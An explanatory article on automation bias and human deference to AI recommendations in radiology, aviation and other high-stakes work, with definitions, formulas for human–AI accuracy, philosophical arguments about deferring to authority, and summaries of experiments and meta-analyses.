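# Deference to AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions, and how selection and training change it

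## Advice, deference and error: the basic terms

A decision aid is a system that recommends a judgment or action, which a person may accept or reject. Doctors, pilots, drivers and soldiers all work with automated systems that advise them or act for them, and since at least the 1990s researchers have studied how people respond to them. Much of that research concerns deference, which means adopting an adviser's answer because the adviser gave it, instead of relying on one's own assessment. Deference is often sensible, because the adviser may well be more accurate. It becomes harmful when a person follows advice even though the evidence available to them should have led to a different decision.

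Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray that software has already analysed. A box on the screen marks a possible nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer, but to the radiologist it could as easily be a blood vessel. With one click, the radiologist could open an X-ray of the same patient from two years ago. Doing so would be verification, which means looking up the independent evidence that would show whether the recommendation is right. The radiologist could also accept or dismiss the mark without checking.

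If the radiologist had spotted the nodule before noticing the box, accepting the mark would be agreement rather than deference. An onlooker could not tell the two apart. This makes deference hard to measure, so in many experiments participants give a first answer before they see the advice.

### Four outcomes, and the case of silence

The software's mark is either right or wrong, and the radiologist either follows or rejects it, which gives four combinations. The table lists them, with the names from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) in brackets. The last two rows cover cases where there is something to find but the software marks nothing.

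| Software's output | What the X-ray shows | What the radiologist does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | Nodule | Accepts the mark | Right advice followed (correct adherence) |
| Mark | Nodule | Dismisses the mark | Right advice rejected (detrimental override) |
| Mark | Blood vessel | Accepts the mark | Wrong advice followed (detrimental adherence): a commission error |
| Mark | Blood vessel | Dismisses the mark | Wrong advice rejected (corrective override) |
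| No mark | Nodule | Reports the image as normal because nothing is marked | An omission error |
| No mark | Nodule | Finds the nodule unaided | The person makes good the system's miss |

Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Counting the outcomes separately showed that this made them more inclined to follow the AI's overall advice, whether it was right or wrong, but no better at spotting its mistakes.

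Hospital data are much harder to sort this way. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five trusts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that all used AI software. Doctors later diagnosed 558 lung cancers among these patients. Both the human report and the software had classed the X-ray as abnormal in 450 of these cases, only the software had in 53, only the human report had in 22, and neither had in 33. The median wait for a diagnosis was 38 days where both had classed it as abnormal, 106 days where only the software had, and 177 days where neither had.

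These figures are not enough to classify the 53 as right advice rejected or the 33 as omission errors. "Abnormal" meant abnormal for any reason, so the software may have flagged an enlarged heart in someone whose tumour no reader could have seen. Sorting these cases properly would require knowing what was visible on the image and what the reader thought before seeing the software's output.

Experiments can supply both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions by the first judgment, the advice and the final answer. It defines over-reliance as giving up a right first answer for wrong advice, and "incorrect self-reliance" as keeping a wrong first answer despite right advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) took the same approach in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week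 break, with AI estimates. In about 7% of cases, the experts gave up a correct first judgment because of wrong AI advice. They still performed better overall with the AI than without it.

Where the answer is a number, deference comes in degrees, and researchers measure it as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Zero means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it fully. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, which is the agreement problem again. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier findings that people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and that family doctors who estimated cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way.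 In their own experiment, they used a statistical model to estimate that the AI's number influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. They call this pull anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a piece of information because it came first. Anchoring can shift an answer even when the person never decides to accept the advice.

### Errors, and the habits that produce them

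The psychologist Linda Skitka developed much of this vocabulary with Kathleen Mosier in research for NASA. In *Automation*, Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite contrary indications. This definition of a commission error is a little stricter than the table's. If the patient had no earlier X-ray and the vessel looked exactly like a nodule, a radiologist who accepted the mark would still be acting on a wrong recommendation, but it is hard to see what they should have done differently.

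A decision aid can raise average performance and still lead its users to make errors they would rarely make alone. In Skitka's experiment, 80 students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could err and that the gauges in front of them never did. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it.

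Omission errors are the harder of the two to guard against, because nothing on the screen prompts a response. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. *MDEF-AI* argues that this habit becomes more dangerous as clinicians trust the system more, because they then infer more from the absence of an alert. Clinicians sometimes catch what the software misses. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), at least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76, including 52 where the AI had missed a fracture. But most readers agreed with one another in these cases, so they reveal little about how a lone reader would do at the end of a shift.

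Automation bias is the habit of using an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence. Commission and omission errors are events that this habit produces. A radiologist with this habit will be right on most days because the software is, and the habit will show only when the software fails.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known reliability and the stakes warrant. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that researchers disagree on whether complacency and automation bias are separate things, and they use the two terms interchangeably themselves. The radiologist's case suggests a reason to keep them apart. One reader never opens the earlier X-ray. Another opens it every time, sees that the spot has not changed in two years, and sides with the software anyway. Only the first is complacent, and telling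 the second to check more would achieve nothing. (Why people fall into either habit is partly a matter of attention, which a later section takes up.)

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though the algorithm is known to be more accurate than the alternative. Rejecting correct advice once does not prove aversion, and neither does a general wariness of machines. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had radiologists in Strasbourg review mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had already marked. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made that reading, mostly because the radiologists rejected the AI's false alarms. They also dismissed thirteen correct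 AI marks, but this was probably not aversion on the whole. The AI correctly cleared 71.5% of healthy cases, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers, so its marks deserved more suspicion.

Calibrated reliance lies between the two failings. It means relying on advice to the degree its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. A person can get good results without meeting this standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a user who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well but is merely complying. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. That test is demanding, since someone who could always tell would not need the advice. A fairer test is whether reliance rises and falls with the signs of accuracy that the person can see. Mishra and colleagues' car buyers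 failed even this test. They followed the AI more often when its assessment of the photographs visibly agreed with its assessment of the specifications, although in that experiment agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation, and many later writers have kept this division. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse means that they rely on it too much, which leads to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, so it includes commission errors, omission errors and complacency. Disuse means that they neglect automation that could have helped.

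They traced disuse mainly to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In breast screening, for example, Sossavi and colleagues estimated that if 0.6% of cases were cancers, reading with the AI first would lead to 208 recalls per 1,000 screens, and only 2.7% of those recalls would be cancer. Reading with a human first would be only slightly better, with 168 recalls, 3.0% of them cancer. A radiologist who learns that most marks are false alarms may start to ignore them, including the few that indicate cancer.

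In Parasuraman and Riley's sense, abuse is committed by designers and managers when they automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. The term does not imply malice. An example would be a hospital that bought the X-ray software and then doubled each radiologist's list, assuming the software does half the work. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason to be careful about blaming the operator for either.

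### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, showed that trust guides reliance without determining it. The common explanation of misuse, that the operator trusted the machine too much, is therefore incomplete. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is what a person does. They connect the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of engaging the system can all interfere.

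The students in Skitka's study, for example, guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives. Training that only lowered their opinion of the aid would have targeted the wrong problem.

Lee and See also describe three aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is how well trust matches the system's capabilities; overtrust exceeds them and distrust falls short. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. Specificity matters a good deal in radiology. Among X-rays on which the software and the human report disagreed, Woznitza and colleagues found that the software had detected 79% of nodules but only 53% of cavities (hollow spaces in the lung), so a single level of trust cannot suit both.

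### Where people now receive such advice

Medicine has the best-documented examples. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany, of whom 260,739 had their mammograms read with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at a similar rate. However, the radiologists chose when to use the AI. In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care.

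*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits, Tesla's driver assistance, and two American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. It finds that the Army's procedures favoured the system and the Navy's favoured the human operator. Tesla's Autopilot fits the definition of a decision aid badly, because it steers the car rather than recommending how to steer. The driver accepts its steering by not intervening, so the typical error is one of omission. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools.

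### Making the final decision without judging

The usual safeguard in all these fields is to have a person make the final decision. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) quotes the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of diagnostic AI. Such rules give a person authority but don't ensure that the person exercises judgment. A signature on the report doesn't show whether the radiologist spent two minutes on both X-rays or two seconds on the box.

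One way to test for deference is to ask whether the decision would have changed if the software had given the opposite advice about the same patient. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. For every case, some residents saw an estimate that matched expert opinion and others saw one that was deliberately wrong. All of them had the same findings and were free to disagree with the estimate. Residents in their fourth or fifth year chose the right management in 90.7% of cases with a matching estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one, so the estimate made almost no difference to them. For residents in their first three years, the share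 fell from 77.3% with a matching estimate to 45.3% with a wrong one.

The experiment was small, and no participant looked at an actual image. The junior residents had full formal authority over the final decision, yet the AI's estimate determined the outcome in a large share of cases. The damage was greater in their recommendations than in their grading of the findings, where accuracy fell from 57.3% to 38.7%. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suspect that a trainee can read a lesion correctly and still defer to the AI on what to do about it.

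*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* concludes that the design of a workflow has to keep the human's part active, not just include a human. It adds that pathologists must keep their own skill at reading tissue, which no interface can supply, even as AI takes over more of the cases, because someone who can no longer read the slide has nothing to check the advice against.

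## When following advice is right and when it does harm

Some diagnostic software is already more accurate than many of the doctors who use it. It can then seem that the doctors should simply do as it recommends. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The adviser is more accurate than the person it advises.
2. The person cannot tell the adviser's errors from its successes.
3. So the person should always follow the adviser.

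### The case for always following

Philosophers first worked out this argument for human authorities. Lackey (2018) quotes a version by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Raz imagines someone who first makes up their own mind, then gives extra weight to an authority's view wherever the two disagree. This person errs as rarely as the authority when the extra weight changes their decision, but as often as before when it doesn't, so they would do better to drop their own judgment altogether.

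In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski builds on Raz and holds that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this preemption. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that they are in a hurry, but doesn't count the hurry as a reason to keep going. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Zagzebski thinks that even thermometers and GPS systems are authorities in this sense.

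She also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to pick green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern and guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The same arithmetic applies to a radiologist who cannot tell good marks from bad ones. Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and the radiologist overrides it at random in one case out of ten. Nine in ten of these overrides will turn a right answer into a wrong one, and accuracy will fall from 90% to 82%.

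### Can the person tell when the adviser is wrong?

The claim that an AI is more accurate than a person usually rests on an average across cases. The chest X-ray software that Woznitza and colleagues studied was much better at detecting nodules than cavities, so a radiologist could be less accurate than the software overall but more accurate for a patient with a cavity.

The premise that errors and successes look alike is more doubtful. Raz's version includes the explicit assumption that "there is no other relevant information available". This is true of the coloured lights, but a radiologist can often check an earlier X-ray, and the students in Skitka's flying task had gauges that were always accurate.

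Lackey objects that preemption leaves people no way to catch an absurd answer. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, the advice sounds absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills, and the doctor's word is supposed to have replaced that knowledge. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer about the pills than about the doctor. To Lackey, this is just weighing evidence. She adds that people would have a better record if they followed an authority except when certain it was wrong than if they always followed it. That is true only if their certainty is a good guide, since someone who is certain too easily would do worse than by always following the authority.

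In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower form of preemption. He agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, since a patient who has set a reason aside cannot also use it to dismiss the doctor. But he points out that correct advice can sound absurd. For example, adding 12 metres to a rope around the equator would let it hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, which most people find hard to believe.

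His own argument is that an expert has normally considered everything the layperson knows, so a layperson who adds their own reasons to the expert's verdict is likely to count the same evidence twice or weigh it badly. The argument holds only if the layperson has no reason to think they know something the expert doesn't.

That condition matters a great deal for decision aids. If the software analysed only today's X-ray, even Grundmann's version of preemption allows the radiologist to use an earlier one, because the software's analysis did not include it. Lackey would reach the same result by weighing the evidence. They would still disagree about a radiologist who has the same evidence as the software and only a feeling that the mark is wrong. Lackey would give that feeling some weight, while Grundmann would normally give it none. How often such feelings are right seems to me an empirical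 question.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts, partly because AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn the user. He proposes that people defer by default to a system with proven superiority, but withhold or revisit that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
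- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how strong the contrary evidence has to be. That depends on how accurate the system is, how well the user spots its errors, and how much harm each kind of error does.

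### What overriding does to accuracy

A simple formula gives the accuracy of a person and an AI working together:

T = a·s + (1 − a)·d

Here T is the pair's accuracy and a is the AI's accuracy. s is the share of cases the person gets right when the AI is right, and d is the share the person gets right when the AI is wrong.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. A trusting user gets 98% of cases right when the AI is right, but only 40% when it is wrong. A sceptical user rejects more good advice, so gets only 88% right when the AI is right, but gets 70% right when it is wrong.

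Trusting user: T = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 92.2%

Sceptical user: T = 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 86.2%

The trusting user improves on the AI's 90%. The sceptic falls short of it, and would have been more accurate by accepting everything.

This happens because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice. For every percentage point of right advice that users reject, they must correct nine percentage points of wrong advice to break even. In general, the pair beats the AI alone only if d is greater than (1 − s) × a ÷ (1 − a). The sceptic rejects 12% of right advice and would have to correct 108% of wrong advice to break even, which is impossible. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, a user who rejected just 2% of right advice could not do better than the AI alone.

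If both users kept their own values of s and d, they would be equally accurate with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and the sceptic would be more accurate with a weaker one. So it makes little sense to recommend one level of scepticism for every system (the section on courses discusses Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument against uniform scepticism).

The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases, assuming a yes-or-no question, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice arrives at the right answer.

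| Per 1,000 cases | Trusting user | Sceptical user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 60 | 30 |
| Right advice rejected | 18 | 108 |
| All errors | 78 | 138 |
| Overrides that were correct | 40 of 58 (69%) | 70 of 178 (39%) |

### When one error costs more than the other

So far, every error has counted the same. If following wrong advice instead does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm is 60k + 18 for the trusting user and 30k + 108 for the sceptic. At k = 3, both totals are 198. Above that, the sceptic does better, despite making more errors. At k = 10, the totals are 618 for the trusting user and 408 for the sceptic.

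Always following advice can be wrong even when both premises of the argument for it are true, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose a detector is right nine times out of ten when it indicates that a gun is unloaded, and its user knows nothing about guns and cannot tell when it is wrong. The user should still treat every gun as loaded, because an accidental shooting is far more than nine times as bad as a needless precaution.

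The ratio can also differ between two outputs of the same system. If a radiologist follows X-ray software that has missed a tumour, the patient may wait months for a diagnosis, whereas following it when it has marked a blood vessel may lead to an unnecessary scan. The radiologist therefore has reason to be more sceptical when the software marks nothing than when it marks something, unless false alarms are so common that the scans themselves do harm or delay other patients.

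### When person and machine make the same mistakes

A second reader is useful only if they are sometimes right where the first is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor is right in 800. If the doctor's 200 errors include all 100 of the AI's, nobody could get more than 900 right by choosing between their answers. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 20 cases, and someone who always chose correctly between them would get about 980 right. The overlap in their errors therefore limits d, the share of cases the person can get right when the AI is wrong.

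The X-rays that Woznitza and colleagues analysed suggest that human and AI errors can overlap heavily. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the human report classed 86 as normal and the software classed 55 as normal. The two groups shared 33 patients, when about 8 would be expected if the errors were unrelated. Some of these tumours were probably invisible to any reader, and in some cases the radiologist may have called the X-ray normal because the software flagged nothing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that people and AI may also make the same errors because they rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

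When a person and a model miss the same cases, the person may do better to follow the model's advice than to check it harder. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a Danish trial in which a model analyzed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The model missed fewer patients than the dispatchers did, and the dispatchers also missed the patients it missed, so they could do little to make up for its errors. Their best chance of finding more cardiac arrests was to act on its alerts. However, the alerts did not significantly increase the number of cardiac arrests that dispatchers identified.

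The dispatchers seem to have neglected the alerts. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt lists as plausible reasons poor communication and training, lack of trust, and the model's many false alarms. The model also gave no explanation that a dispatcher could check. Doubting the alerts may have been more dangerous than trusting them, because an untreated cardiac arrest is usually worse than a needless ambulance trip, but an ambulance sent to the wrong patient may be unavailable for another.

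### Why outcomes are a poor guide to good decisions

If we counted only right and wrong answers, a radiologist who dismissed an AI's mark out of irritation and happened to be right would score higher than one who reasonably accepted a mark that turned out to be wrong.

Most published measures of reliance still start from such counts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies and found three ways of classifying decisions. The traditional approach uses only the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness approach also uses the person's first answer, and excludes cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. The dominance approach labels every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The table shows how the three approaches treat four of the eight possible combinations.

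| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

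The traditional approach wrongly counts error overlap as over-reliance when someone made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

The appropriateness approach produces two scores. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. A gullible user will score well on the first and badly on the second, and a single accuracy figure would hide that difference. There is little evidence about how professionals score, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

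How often people follow advice does not by itself show whether they are right to follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases and a user who follows it in two-thirds of cases. The final decisions will all be right if the user overrides only the AI's errors, but only a third will be right if the user overrides only correct advice.

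Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that outcome-based measures of reliance can contradict each other. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and a user decides correctly in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. The user's overall accuracy is 88.5%, below the 90% they would reach by always following the AI, which suggests too little reliance. But the user follows wrong advice in 70 of every 1,000 cases and rejects right advice in only 45, which suggests too much.

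Their solution is to compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. This ideal decision-maker will sometimes be wrong too, so the comparison doesn't penalise people for errors that nobody could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the user did. This splits the user's shortfall into two parts:

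- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions did far more harm. The method estimates the ideal from the experiment's own data, which can make the ideal look better than it is, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

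Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simpler measure, the pair's gain over the better partner divided by the better partner's score. If the AI is the better partner, this is +2.4% for the trusting user above and −4.2% for the sceptic. They also recommend testing people regularly without the AI, since a pair can do well while the person's skill declines. So far, they have tried their measures only in a simulation.

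### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

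People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. By the formula above, people working with the AI must have correctly classified at least 63% of the bird images it got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

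Guo and colleagues found something consistent with this when they reanalysed another experiment on hotel reviews. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from seeing the participants' answers as well as the AI's, so no amount of training in when to trust the AI could have helped the participants much.

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

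The comparison with the better partner comes from only 54 experiments, and the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, although other differences between the studies might explain this. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems in it are probably older than those now in use.

The medical evidence is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

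These averages are a good reason not to assume that adding a person improves a decision, but a weaker reason to remove the person, because they don't account for how much harm each error causes. The sceptic in the example above is less accurate than the AI alone and would count as a failure in both meta-analyses. But if following wrong advice does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, having the sceptic check the AI is still better than accepting everything it recommends.

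## Why people miss failures and accept wrong advice

A person who reviews an AI's advice is useful only while they keep checking it, and people who work with reliable systems tend to stop, usually without deciding to. For example, a radiologist with new X-ray software might start by opening the patient's earlier X-ray every time the software marks something. The software is usually right, so these checks take effort but almost never find a mistake, while the list of unread X-rays keeps growing. The radiologist gradually spends less time on each check, then checks only occasionally, and turns to work where their effort makes a visible difference. By the time the software makes a serious mistake, the radiologist has long since stopped checking, and nothing prompts them to start again.

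Some of this is sensible. A check is worth making if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Checking a more reliable system prevents less harm, so its users ought to check less. But experience teaches them more about the effort of checking, which they make every time, than about the harm from a missed error, which may surface years later or in another hospital. Errors also become too rare for users to learn much from them. If the software is right 94% of the time, a radiologist has an even chance of finding an error within about 11 checks. At 99% it takes about 69 checks, and at 99.9% nearly 700.

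*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an analysis of 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American collection of voluntary reports. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. People who report on themselves may find it easier to admit that they were busy than that they trusted a machine too much.

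### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

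After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So they were able to see the failures, but missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel and the routine gave them no reason to check it again.

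The comparison was between steady and changing reliability, so it doesn't prove that good automation makes people complacent. A mediocre system can apparently make people complacent too, as long as its reliability is steady.

### When a better system lets more errors through

Higher reliability can still make matters worse, and the terms from the previous section show when. If a is the share of cases the system gets right and d is the share of its errors that the person corrects, then

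errors that get through = (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Suppose a system detects 90 of every 100 faults, and its operator, who knows it needs watching, catches 8 of the 10 it misses. Two faults get through. After an upgrade, the system detects 96, and the operator, who now almost never finds a missed fault, catches only 1 of the remaining 4. Three faults get through, one more than before the upgrade.

This can happen only if the operator's vigilance falls faster than the system improves. An operator who was already catching few failures has little vigilance to lose. The students in Skitka's study, for example, missed between two and three of the six events that their aid failed to announce. If it had failed to announce only two, they could have missed at most two, even if they had stopped monitoring entirely. The danger is therefore greatest where people used to monitor well and the few remaining failures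 are the most harmful ones.

People are less likely to catch a given failure when the system is more reliable, even if the total number of errors has fallen. This is one reason why accidents with very reliable automation can look baffling afterwards.

### The same gauges, with and without an aid

Everyone in the 1993 experiment had automation, so the experiment could not show how well people would have monitored without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison with a flying task they published in 1999. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who looked too late missed the event.

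Students without the aid had the same gauges and map, and they missed almost none of the six events that the aid failed to report to the other students. They had kept scanning the gauges and map because they had no other way to know when to act.

The steering results fit the attentional explanation less well. If the aid had freed attention for steering, the students who had it should have steered better. They didn't, and they found the task just as hard as the others did. They may not have used the freed attention for anything in particular, or their steering may have improved too little to detect.

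Skitka also considered a social explanation, that people hand over responsibility to a machine as they might to a colleague. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered the questions about responsibility after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than what caused it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) compares handing over responsibility in this way to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, as when people clap less loudly together than alone.

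### Pilots and the false engine fire

Students using a joystick have little experience and little at stake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. As the pilots prepared, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators besides the automated alert would show an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported a fire.

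Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the right rule and had the evidence to apply it, but in the moment the alert seems to have replaced the check they themselves considered necessary. Their own answers rule out the otherwise fair defense of the shutdown, that ignoring a real fire is far worse than losing a healthy engine.

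Aviation Today mentions another study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. A paper checklist makes the crew check each item themselves, which may explain the difference.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make the pilots more careful by holding some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did check the automation more often. That agrees with what the students reported about off-loading responsibility, and it has the same weakness, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The results still suggest that an airline would achieve little just by telling pilots they are responsible for the outcome, since they already know that.

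### One account of both failings

By 2010, researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single account. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated task for the operator's attention. They argued that automation bias also depends on attention, although it had seemed to be a flawed mental shortcut. A person who treats an alert as sufficient doesn't pay enough attention to the other indicators to notice the error. Whether this happens depends on the combination of person, situation and automation.

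A pilot may never look at the other indicators, or may look at them without noticing that they contradict the alert. Both are failures of attention, and experiments in simulated process control distinguish between them (described in the section on training with deliberate failures).

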